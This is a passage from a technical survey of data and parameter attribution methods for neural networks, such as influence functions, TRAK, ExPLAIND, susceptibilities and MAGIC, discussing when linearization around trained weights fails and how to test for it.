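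| GPT-2 small | TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| GPT-2 small | EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 |

On both image models, TracIn with learned weights beat unweighted TRAK. For these models, a single learned weight per layer apparently recovered much of the benefit of TRAK's inverse matrix, probably because gradients and curvature differ so much in scale between layers. On GPT-2, the weights did not recover much of that benefit, and the inverse matrix was still useful.

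The gains were smaller on a more direct test. Li and colleagues took the 128 top-scoring training texts for a query, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. Learned weights increased this number from 4.66 to 5.60 percentage points for TracIn, but only from 7.77 to 7.88 for TRAK. EK-FAC, which had the best LDS, scored lower than TRAK with or without the weights.

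The weights can also be specific to one aspect of an output. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on pictures with known subjects, styles and backgrounds, then learned separate weights for each aspect. For subjects not used to learn the weights, the share of the top ten training images that showed the right subject rose from 19% to 51%. For styles it rose from 62% to 73%, and for backgrounds from 18% to 27%.

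Weighted scores are useful for ranking, but they no longer add up to a predicted change in output, so someone who needs the size of an effect should use the unweighted blocks.

### Following the whole training run

All the methods above compute gradients at one or a few sets of weights. Eichin and colleagues' ExPLAIND follows the entire training run, so it doesn't need the stationary point that makes the contribution table add up. It extends earlier work on plain gradient descent to AdamW, including mini-batches, momentum and changing learning rates.

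The derivation starts from the fact that the final output equals the initial output plus the changes made at each step. For one step, draw a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The change in output is exactly the average gradient along this line times the movement:

$$f(x;\theta_{s+1})-f(x;\theta_s)=\bar g_s(x)^\top(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s),\qquad \bar g_s(x)=\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f\big(x;\theta_s+t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)\big)\,dt.$$

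AdamW's movement is itself a sum, with one term for each training example and one for weight decay:

$$\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s=-\sum_i u_s(x_i)-\eta_s\lambda\theta_s,\qquad u_s(x_i)=\sum_{r\le s}c_{s,r}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\theta_r)}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\epsilon}.$$

The inner sum covers the steps $r$ at which example $i$ was in the batch. The coefficient $c_{s,r}$ combines the learning rate, the example's weight in the batch and the fading effect of momentum, while $\hat v_s$ is AdamW's running average of squared gradients, separate for each parameter. Substituting this into the first equation and adding up the steps gives

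$$f(x;\theta_N)=f(x;\theta_0)-\sum_s\sum_i\bar g_s(x)^\top u_s(x_i)-\sum_s\eta_s\lambda\,\bar g_s(x)^\top\theta_s .$$

Each inner product is a sum over parameters, so the result is an array with axes for steps, examples and parameters. Summing over steps gives a table like the earlier one, plus separate entries for the initial output and weight decay. Summing over steps, examples and the parameters within each layer gives layer scores, and other components can be scored the same way.

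Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and output $\theta^2$, and one training step moves the weight from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4. The gradient $2\theta$ averages 3 over the step, and multiplying this average by the weight change of 1 gives the exact output change of 3. The gradient at the start is 2, so a method that used it instead would miss a third of the output change. If one example contributed 1.4 to the weight change, another −0.2, and weight decay −0.2, their shares of the output change are 4.2, −0.6 and −0.6, which add up to 3.

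The test input and the training examples have different feature vectors here. The vector $\bar g_s(x)$ is an average output gradient over the current step, while $u_s(x_i)$ contains rescaled loss gradients from this step and earlier ones. Swapping the two inputs would therefore change the result, unlike with the tangent kernel. The division by example is also incomplete, because every example in a batch affects $\hat v_s$ but the method takes $\hat v_s$ as given.

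A computer has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at several points along each line. Eichin and colleagues compared the reconstructed predictions with those of the trained network:

| Network and task | Agreement, 10 points | Agreement, 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| Transformer, modular addition | 0.748 | 1.0 |

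Ten points were too few for the transformer; the agreement at 100 confirms that the calculation is accurate. As with the surrogates, though, matching totals don't show that the individual shares are correct.

### Computation

The full array would have almost 800 billion entries for one output on one test input, because the transformer has roughly 100,000 weights and Eichin and colleagues trained it for 1,939 steps on 4,000 examples. If only layer scores are needed, one can sum the training gradients over examples before taking the inner products, which gives the same result with far less computation.

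Even so, applying the method to the small models took about 20 hours on an H200 GPU, while training and retraining them took less than 5 hours on part of an older GPU. On the digit classifier, computing the data scores took 170 seconds, compared with 114 for TRAK, but that network was trained for only 20 steps. Skipping steps is another way to reduce the work. In a longer run on digits, the 60% of steps that changed a held-out loss the most were enough to reproduce nearly all predictions.

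### Pruning, grokking and a large language model

To test the parameter scores, Eichin and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring weights of the digit classifier and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned with a popular method that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. Its output probabilities also stayed closer to the original network's, but retraining itself moves a network away from the original, so the accuracy result is more informative. A comparison with the simpler score $\theta_k\,\partial_k f$ would show whether following the whole training run is worth the computation.

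Eichin and colleagues then studied *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. The transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. By step 800 it fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was still near zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939. According to the layer scores, the output layer dominated during memorization, then the middle layers became more important, and finally the embeddings. The relative influence of weight decay was also highest at the end. They concluded that the middle layers had learned a general method for the task, and that the outer layers later adapted to it.

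This hypothesis came from the scores, and the best support for it is a separate experiment that tested it by moving layers into new networks. The new networks started with the attention layer and first linear layer from the finished network and random weights elsewhere. They generalized within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase.

The second case was EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 37 available checkpoints from the first phase of pretraining. The experiment simulated a single update on 3,072 text sequences at each checkpoint and divided up the resulting change in loss on held-out text. This took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU. The average change was −0.0006, and the error in reproducing it was more than 10,000 times smaller.

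Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. After that, the attention layers contributed more. These results describe what one typical batch would have done at 37 points in training and leave out the updates in between. They can't show which documents led the finished model to produce a particular output.

### Why an exact account of one run doesn't predict another

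ExPLAIND's data scores did no better than simpler ones at predicting the effect of changing the training data. On cats and dogs, their LDS was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and single-model TRAK. On digits, they performed about as well as TracIn and worse than TRAK, except when single examples were removed.

In the one-weight model, even an exact share doesn't predict the effect of removing an example. The example that pushed the weight by −0.2 had a share of −0.6, but removing it would raise the output by 0.84 rather than 0.6, because the weight would move to 2.2 and the output would be 4.84. The share uses the average gradient along a line that ends at 2, and removing the example changes where that line ends.

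In a longer run, the discrepancy can grow. After the first changed step, every later gradient is computed at different weights, so the other examples' contributions to the updates change too. AdamW's running averages also change. The exact decomposition uses only gradients from the actual run, so it doesn't capture these changes. Eichin and colleagues make the related point that the LDS measures the effect of data on an average training run, whereas their scores describe one specific run.

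Influence functions, by contrast, estimate these responses, but only approximately. Path-based scores are more suitable for explaining how a particular run arrived at its output, but I would choose influence functions or TRAK to decide what to remove from a dataset.

### Susceptibilities

Another way to connect data with components is to ask how a component would respond if the training data shifted slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a *susceptibility*. They estimate it by sampling weights near the trained weights $\theta^*$ from the distribution

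$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss, $\beta$ controls how strongly low loss is preferred, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $\theta^*$. The sampler is essentially gradient descent with added random noise.

For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the increase in average loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected value of $\phi_C$ changes as the data distribution shifts, divided by $n\beta$. It equals a covariance under the original distribution, so nothing has to be retrained. For a shift toward one token $y$ in context $x$, with loss $\ell_{xy}$, it is

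$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

In practice, we sample weights, record both quantities for each sample, and compute how they vary together. Repeating this for many heads and tokens gives a head-by-token table. After subtracting each head's average, a negative entry means that perturbing the head in ways that raise the overall loss also tends to make the token less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative entry as the head helping to predict the token, and a positive entry as the head suppressing it.

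The table looks similar to the gradient table but measures something different. Take a component with one weight, and let $v$ be its distance from the trained value. Suppose the average loss rises by $\frac12hv^2$, the token's loss changes by $gv+\frac12cv^2$, and the samples of $v$ are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance of $v^2$ with $v$ is zero by symmetry, which leaves

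$$\chi=-\tfrac12\,h\,(c-h)\,\sigma^4 .$$

This expression does not contain the gradient $g$. With $h=2$ and $\sigma^2=1$, a token with curvature $c=4$ has a susceptibility of −2, and one with $c=1$ has a susceptibility of 1. So near a minimum, the gradient table compares the tokens' slopes, while the susceptibility table mostly compares their curvatures.

Replacing $\phi_C$ with the loss on one test input gives a Bayesian form of influence function, as Baker and colleagues point out. If the losses are roughly linear over the sampled region, the covariance is approximately a gradient inner product weighted by an inverse curvature matrix.

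The tables also differ in which entries can be added up. The susceptibility for a whole dataset is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities. But the entries for different heads don't add up to the response of the whole network, because each entry comes from varying one head's weights with the others frozen. The table also can't be used to explain a particular output, since $\phi_C$ depends on the average loss.

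Baker and colleagues computed the table for a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters, then ran principal component analysis on each layer separately. The first principal component was nearly the same for all heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

The second pattern separated the heads of the *induction circuit* from the other heads. This circuit continues repeated text. For example, if "Prior Art" appeared earlier, it predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. In the data, the pattern separated repeated sequences from word endings. The result held for four independently trained networks. However, the pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance in the two layers, and earlier work had already identified the circuit in this network. Such a small pattern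 would be harder to recognize as meaningful in a model whose circuits are unknown.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They removed the pattern common to all tokens and grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities. This produced 510 interpretable clusters, such as variable names in mathematics and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features found in a larger Pythia model by sparse autoencoders, which learn recurring patterns in a network's activations.

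Sampling is the main weakness. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood, and each component needs its own set of samples.

### Choosing data by inverting the table

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the same table in reverse. If $\chi$ has a row for each component and a column for each kind of data, a small change $dh$ in the data mixture changes the components' expected values by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. To get a desired change, they solve for the data with the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the mixture that works:

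$$dh=\chi^{+}\,d\mu_{\text{target}} .$$

Suppose one component's value rises by 2 for each unit of the first kind of data and by 1 for each unit of the second, while another component's value rises by 1 and 2, respectively. To raise the first component's value by 1 without changing the second component's, we increase the first kind of data by $2/3$ of a unit and reduce the second kind by $1/3$.

The entries in the contribution table are shares of an existing output, not responses to a change in the data, so the table can't be used this way. Inversion can also amplify noise, because the pseudoinverse divides each pattern by its strength. In the second layer of Baker and colleagues' network, the induction pattern was about 16 times weaker than the first pattern, so inversion would amplify errors in the induction direction about 16 times as much as errors in the first.

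In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted only the induction circuit, reweighting tokens according to the second pattern. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new networks at each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form earlier, and networks with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

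This confirms that the table identified relevant tokens. But many of those tokens were repeated phrases, and it isn't surprising that a network learns less about repetition when repetition doesn't count in training. A useful comparison would have been to reweight all repeated phrases without using susceptibilities.

In the second, harder test, small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could fit this data perfectly by checking the nesting or by only checking that the two numbers were equal. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

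Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the *local learning coefficient* of both kinds of solution. This coefficient is lower when the weights can vary more without raising the loss, and theory predicts that training tends toward solutions with a lower value. They didn't apply the full inverse. Under simplifying assumptions it reduces to the difference between a string's two susceptibilities, so they looked for strings with large differences and generated more like them. Then they trained 100 networks on each dataset:

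| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, even though the two rules classify every added string identically. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. In that case the coefficients also rose for the nesting solutions and hardly changed for the counting ones, as planned.

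Adding the "almost equal" strings lowered the coefficient for both counting and nesting solutions, and lowered it more for nesting, although it was expected to rise for counting. The table therefore helped to find useful data, but the mechanism inferred from it was wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for a first-order calculation.

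## Where linearization around trained weights fails, and how to test for it

A change that is too large for a first-order calculation can spoil most of the scores described so far, not only a data mixture derived from susceptibilities. People often describe this risk by saying that attribution methods assume a linear network, but that phrase merges three assumptions:

- *Outputs are linear in the weights near the trained solution.* If the weights move by $\Delta\theta$, the output changes by $g(x)^\top\Delta\theta$.
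- *Retraining stays near that solution.* After a change in the data, fitting again ends at weights close enough for this formula to hold.
- *Outputs are linear in the data weights*, the multipliers $w_i$ on the training examples' losses. Removing an example lowers its multiplier from 1 to 0, and the slope at 1 then predicts the whole effect.

An influence function for removing an example relies on all three. A parameter score that predicts an ablation relies only on the first, but requires it to hold over a much longer distance. Shares in the contribution table rely on none of them, because they divide up an output that has already been computed.

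### One assumption can hold while another fails

In the ridge example, outputs are linear in the weights everywhere. If $w$ is the multiplier on the second training example, refitting gives the test prediction

$$0.5+\frac{3.75\,w}{1+1.5\,w},$$

which is 2.0 at $w=1$ and curves as $w$ falls. The slope at $w=1$ is 0.6, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.30 for halving the multiplier and 0.60 for deleting the example. Refitting gives falls of 0.43 and 1.50. The first assumption holds perfectly here, and the third fails.

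Retraining can also end far from the original trained weights even when the model is linear. Suppose the model $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ is trained without a penalty on the single input $(1,1)$ with label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Gradient descent from weights $(0,0)$ ends at weights $(1,1)$, which predict 0 for the input $(1,-1)$. A run that starts at weights $(2,0)$ stays there and predicts 2 for the same input. Both runs use the same training data, so no score for the data can explain the difference.

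A model's outputs can also be linear in the multipliers on its training examples but not in its weights. Suppose a model outputs $\theta^3$ for every input, and we fit it by squared error to the targets 1 and 15, with multipliers that add up to 1. The fitted output is the weighted average of the targets, so it is linear in the multipliers. Changing them from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ raises the output from 1 to 8 and moves $\theta$ from 1 to 2. Linearizing the output around $\theta=1$ gives only 4 at $\theta=2$. A first-order estimate in the multipliers still gives 8, because it overestimates how far $\theta$ moves, which cancels the error from linearizing the output.

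### The gap between influence estimates and retraining

The 2022 study by Bae and colleagues, which found that influence estimates match a modified problem much better than they match retraining, also split the gap into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the trained ones.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
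- The *non-convergence gap* arises because further training changes an unfinished network even if nobody deletes anything.
- The *linearization error* is the difference between solving the modified problem and solving a linearized version of it.
- The *solver error* comes from approximating the inverse curvature matrix.

For each model, they deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times in all, and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. Some results are below. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the models have different kinds of output.

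| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network, clothing | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

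The first three parts dominate in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested. They call these parts gaps rather than errors because each is a difference between the answers to two different questions. The non-convergence gap is largest for the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

The small linearization errors apply to the deletion of a single example in the modified problem, which penalizes movement away from the trained weights. They don't show that a network is nearly linear between one trained solution and another. The linearization error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger parts of the data, and fell as they made the network wider. Tong and colleagues' analysis of TRAK is a stricter test because it compares scores with actual retraining, and there the linearization error is as large as the influence itself.

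Damping can hide the problem. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors, since it keeps the weights close to where they started, but it widened the proximity gap. The estimates became more accurate for the modified question but less accurate for the original one. Stronger weight decay during training reduced all five parts.

If a network has not finished training, correcting for the effect of further training removes much of the gap between influence estimates and measured results. Bae and colleagues continued training the network twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference, which largely cancels that effect. On four small datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.05 to 0.44 with the results of ordinary continued training, and 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference. Tests of influence scores that use continued training should therefore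 include a control run with nothing deleted.

### When the tangent kernel changes

Scores computed at trained weights require the tangent kernel to stay roughly fixed only between those weights and the ones that retraining would reach. This is a weaker condition than outputs being linear in the weights along the whole path of training, which would make the gradients constant and keep the kernel from ever changing.

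The studies of the "after kernel" showed that a network's kernel usually changes a great deal during training from scratch. Sun and Valaee could keep a network close to its linearization only with a penalty that reduced its accuracy.

In theory, a very wide network avoids the problem. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, argue that this remedy is unavailable for networks with attention. They studied a simplified attention step with no softmax and no trainable weights. It replaces each image with a sum of all the training images, weighted by their inner products with it. If the rows of $X$ are the images, the result is $XX^\top X$, which then goes into an ordinary two-layer ReLU network. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and measured how far their outputs were from those of the infinite-width kernel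 model:

| Network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Digits, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, no attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

Without attention, the distance between the network and its kernel model fell as the network got wider. With attention, it rose on CIFAR-10 and went up and down on the digits. However, at every width in the table, the CIFAR-10 networks with attention were still closer to their kernel model than those without it, so the results are evidence that attention changes how the distance varies with width, not that it makes the distance larger.

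The theoretical argument starts from the matrix $G=XX^\top$ of inner products between images. Attention turns $G$ into $G^3$, which cubes its condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Minoza and colleagues derive a required width on the order of $\kappa^6 n\log n$. Since $\kappa$ is about 1,200 for the digits and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, this gives widths above $10^{24}$ and $10^{29}$.

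The word "cannot" in the title is stronger than this argument supports. The proof, as outlined, uses an upper bound on how far the kernel at initialization deviates from its limit. This gives a sufficient width, but it doesn't prove that narrower networks must fail. The experiments also rescale each image to length 1 after the attention step, but the formula $G^3$ omits this rescaling.

In a second experiment, more closely related to attribution, Minoza and colleagues computed influence scores from the kernel, slightly altered the most influential 10% of training images with an adversarial attack, and counted how many scores changed sign. With ten classes of digits, 28.9% of the scores changed sign in the network with attention and 3.3% in the one without. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 19.1% and 3.1%, but when the task was only to tell cars from planes, the two rates were similar (14.0% and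 15.5%). Because the scores came from a leave-one-out formula, the sign changes show that the scores are sensitive to small changes in the images, but they don't show that the scores predict retraining badly.

The results of Minoza and colleagues support the conclusion that width alone doesn't justify using the initial kernel in place of the trained one. Their own conclusion, that TRAK and EK-FAC scores for transformers have no theoretical basis, goes too far, because both methods use gradients at trained weights and neither needs the infinite-width kernel. Softmax attention made all the images nearly identical in their setup, so we can infer little from the results about attention in a working language model.

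The earlier results on fine-tuning are more encouraging but less direct. Kernel regression succeeds at pretrained weights, which suggests that the kernel doesn't have to change much during fine-tuning, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found a noticeable gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearization.

### Influence that changes sign during training

A changing kernel can reverse an example's effect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a two-layer network without activation functions, which learned 15 features of eight objects, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network multiplies two weight matrices, so its output is linear in its input but not in its weights. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species.

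Lee and colleagues removed one object at a time from the training data, retrained the network, and compared the losses throughout training. Early on, including the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, including the dog increased the loss on the sparrow.

They also removed the dog example for only 100 epochs at a time. This raised the cat's loss most when the removal began near epoch 3,000 and lowered it most when the removal began near epoch 6,000. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier.

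An analytical formula for this network and a Bayesian influence function both agreed with retraining. The Bayesian influence function measures how two examples' losses vary together when the weights are randomly perturbed. But for the published comparison, Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings whose results agreed best with retraining, so the formula is the more independent check.

They then applied the Bayesian method to saved checkpoints of Pythia-14M. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets at first helped the model predict each other, but this relationship soon reversed. The language results mostly rely on these correlations rather than on retraining, but one intervention supports them. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the induction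 circuit began to form sped up its formation more than doing so beforehand.

A gradient inner product at the final weights estimates how the finished network would respond to slightly more or less training on an example. This estimate may have the opposite sign from the example's effect earlier in training. TracIn includes earlier stages by summing scores from many checkpoints, but Lee and colleagues point out that effects of opposite sign can then cancel. Keeping the checkpoints' scores separate therefore helps in finding out when an example mattered.

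### Why ablation strains the approximation more

Deleting one of $n$ training examples usually moves the weights by an amount proportional to $1/n$, whereas ablation sets a weight or a whole component to zero regardless of dataset size.

The earlier network with one hidden neuron amounts to $f=\theta_1\theta_2$ at $(2,3)$. Each weight has a score of 6, so the scores predict that zeroing both will lower the output by 12, but it can fall only by 6. The exact change for a move $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ shows what is missing:

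$$f(2+\delta_1,\,3+\delta_2)-f(2,3)=3\delta_1+2\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_2 .$$

The parameter scores include the first two terms but not the product. For a small move, the product hardly matters. If both weights move a fraction $t$ of the way to zero, the predicted fall is $12t$ and the actual fall is $12t-6t^2$:

| Fraction of the way to zero | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
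| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.1194 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.14 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 100% |

A deletion that moved the weights by 1% would be in the top row, and ablation is in the bottom row. The gradients are equally accurate in both cases.

Linearization can also understate importance. If $f=\min(1,\theta_1+\theta_2)$ at the same weights, the output is 1 and both scores are 0. Zeroing either weight alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is large enough, but zeroing both lowers it to 0. Components that can substitute for each other can therefore look unimportant by their gradients and even by single ablations.

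The direction of the change also affects how accurate the linearization is. Retraining after deleting an example mostly changes the weights in directions that keep the loss on the other examples low. Ablation is not constrained in this way, so it can put the network into states that never occurred in training, where gradients at the trained weights predict the effect poorly.

### Differentiating through the training run

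For data scores, we can avoid the first two assumptions by treating training as a function of the multipliers $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and differentiating the final output with respect to each one. The calculation goes backward through the training run. At each step, it computes how much each multiplier directly affected that update and how much a change in the weights at that point would have affected the final output.

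A run of two steps shows how this differs from an influence function. Let the output be a single weight $\theta$, starting at 0, and let the loss be $\frac w2(\theta-1)^2$. With a step size of 0.5, the weight is $0.5w$ after the first step and $w-0.25w^2$ after the second, which at $w=1$ means 0.5 and then 0.75. Working backward from $w=1$:

- The second step's direct effect has a slope of $0.5\cdot(1-0.5)=0.25$.
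- The first step's direct effect has a slope of 0.5, but the second step halves any change in the weight, so 0.25 of it reaches the output.

Differentiating through training gives the exact total slope, 0.5. The influence formula at the final weight gives 0.25, because it treats training as finished and ignores the first step. Even the exact slope underestimates the effect of fully deleting the example, which lowers the weight by 0.75, to 0.

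*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied this to real networks. Saving the weights after every step would take too much storage, so its algorithm, REPLAY, keeps only a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. REPLAY comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which used it on models with up to 2 billion parameters. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to measure how each training trajectory affects a policy learned by imitation.

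Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with those MAGIC predicted. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions also had the right magnitude, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's were off by at least a factor of ten.

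This comparison somewhat favors MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data so that only the removed examples differed between runs, a setting they call single-model attribution. TRAK instead estimates the average effect over many training runs, and its published LDS values mostly come from removing half the data. The figures of 0.96 and 0.97 are therefore not comparable with those values.

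MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each test output, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant as the number of test outputs grows. MAGIC's grows in proportion, so 500 outputs take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

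Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of test outputs. They measure a limited number of combinations, then use one additional forward pass for each to estimate every output's scores from them. Their method SPELL chooses combinations that give each output equal importance, which suits the LDS. The table shows its LDS for 500 test outputs, next to exact differentiation with one backward pass per output:

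| Model, share of data removed | SPELL, 50 passes | SPELL, 100 passes | Exact, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Language model on short stories, 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Language model on short stories, 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

SPELL reaches about half of the exact method's LDS with a fifth of the backward passes. It does better than the other low-compute options Chen and colleagues tried, such as random combinations (0.36 on CIFAR-10 with 100 passes and 1% removed), but it loses much of the accuracy that makes the exact method attractive.

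A second method, MAGE, minimizes the total error in the scores instead. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. A few test outputs with very large scores dominate the total error, so it can be low even when a method estimates the other outputs' scores badly. When approximating scores for many outputs, it is better to check the error for each output separately.

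The exact method's column is also evidence about linearity in the data weights. Its scores are true derivatives for that training run, so their errors come almost entirely from the size of the deletion. For the network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 as the share of data removed rose from 1% to 5%, while for the fine-tuned language model it stayed above 0.99. Chen and colleagues caution that the two settings aren't directly comparable, since the datasets, optimizers and architectures differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if fine-tuning responds more linearly to changes in its data.

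Even without sketching, the scores have three limitations. They are first-order in the data weights, so they become less accurate as more data is deleted. They describe one run, and predicting an average run requires repeating the calculation with several seeds. The derivative is also useful only if training is smooth, that is, if a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers have to modify them. One simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit the effect of the data used in those steps.

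### Tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive

**Gradient norm.** For an influence function, this test compares two norms at the final weights. The first is the norm of the gradient of the full training objective, including the penalty. The second is the norm of one example's loss gradient divided by $n$, which is the push on the weights that deleting the example would remove. With 50,000 examples and a typical gradient norm of 5, the second norm is 0.0001. If the first is still 0.001, further training would push the weights ten times harder than the deletion. In a retraining experiment, the outputs would then shift in a similar way whichever example is missing. A small objective gradient rules out only this problem and doesn't test linearity.

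**Outputs along a line.** Pick a direction $d$ in weight space and compare $f(x;\theta+td)$ with $f(x;\theta)+t\,g(x)^\top d$ for several values of $t$, such as 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. This takes one gradient per test input and a few forward passes. The direction should match the intended use:

- To test a deletion score, use the change in weights that the influence function predicts.
- To test an ablation score, use the line on which the component's weights go to zero.

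Random directions are less useful, because a network's output may barely respond to most of them. If the error roughly quadruples when $t$ doubles, as in the product example, the output is curved. The values of $t$ with an acceptable error then show how far the scores can be trusted. A sudden bend suggests that ReLU neurons have switched on or off. Disagreement at the smallest $t$ usually means a programming error or too little numerical precision.

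One test is to compute the scores at several late checkpoints and compare the rankings for each test input. A steady drift in the rankings means that the kernel is still changing, and sign changes in the scores suggest that an example's role depends on the stage of training. A more direct test is to compute the tangent kernels for a few hundred examples at two checkpoints, treat each kernel matrix as a vector, and take the cosine between the two. A cosine near 1 means that the kernel has changed little except in scale, and rescaling alone doesn't affect a ranking by inner products.

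The next step is to repeat the calculation for networks trained with different seeds. If each network's checkpoints agree with each other but the networks disagree, the scores are specific to individual runs, and only their average across runs is relevant to a newly trained model. Agreement across both checkpoints and networks is reassuring but, as with repeated projections, doesn't rule out a shared linearization error.

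One test is to ablate components one at a time, then in pairs and larger groups, and compare each fall in output with the sum of the parameter scores. It needs no training, so it comes before the comparison of seeds if no other trained networks are available. A sum that is too large for the group, when the scores are right for each component alone, suggests that the components act in sequence, like the two factors of a product. A sum that is too small suggests that the components back each other up or that the output is saturated. If the scores don't match even the single ablations, the gradients aren't reliable for a change as large as removing one component, and it is better to report the measured ablations.

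Retraining on subsets of the data takes the most compute of any test, but it is the only one that measures what a data score is supposed to predict. The standard version is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The share of data removed should match the intended use, because a method that does well when half the data is missing may still do poorly at predicting the effect of deleting ten documents. Since the LDS ignores the size of the scores, it also helps to plot the predicted changes against the actual ones.

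Varying how the models are retrained can show which assumption fails:

| Pattern | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Scores match runs that continue from the trained weights, but not runs from new seeds | Retraining doesn't stay near the solution |
| Scores match retraining of the linearized model, but not of the network | Outputs aren't linear in the weights |
| Scores match retraining of the linearized model for small deletions, but not for large ones | Outputs aren't linear in the data weights |
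| Scores match neither the network nor its linearization, even for small deletions | Damping, projection or the approximate inverse is at fault |

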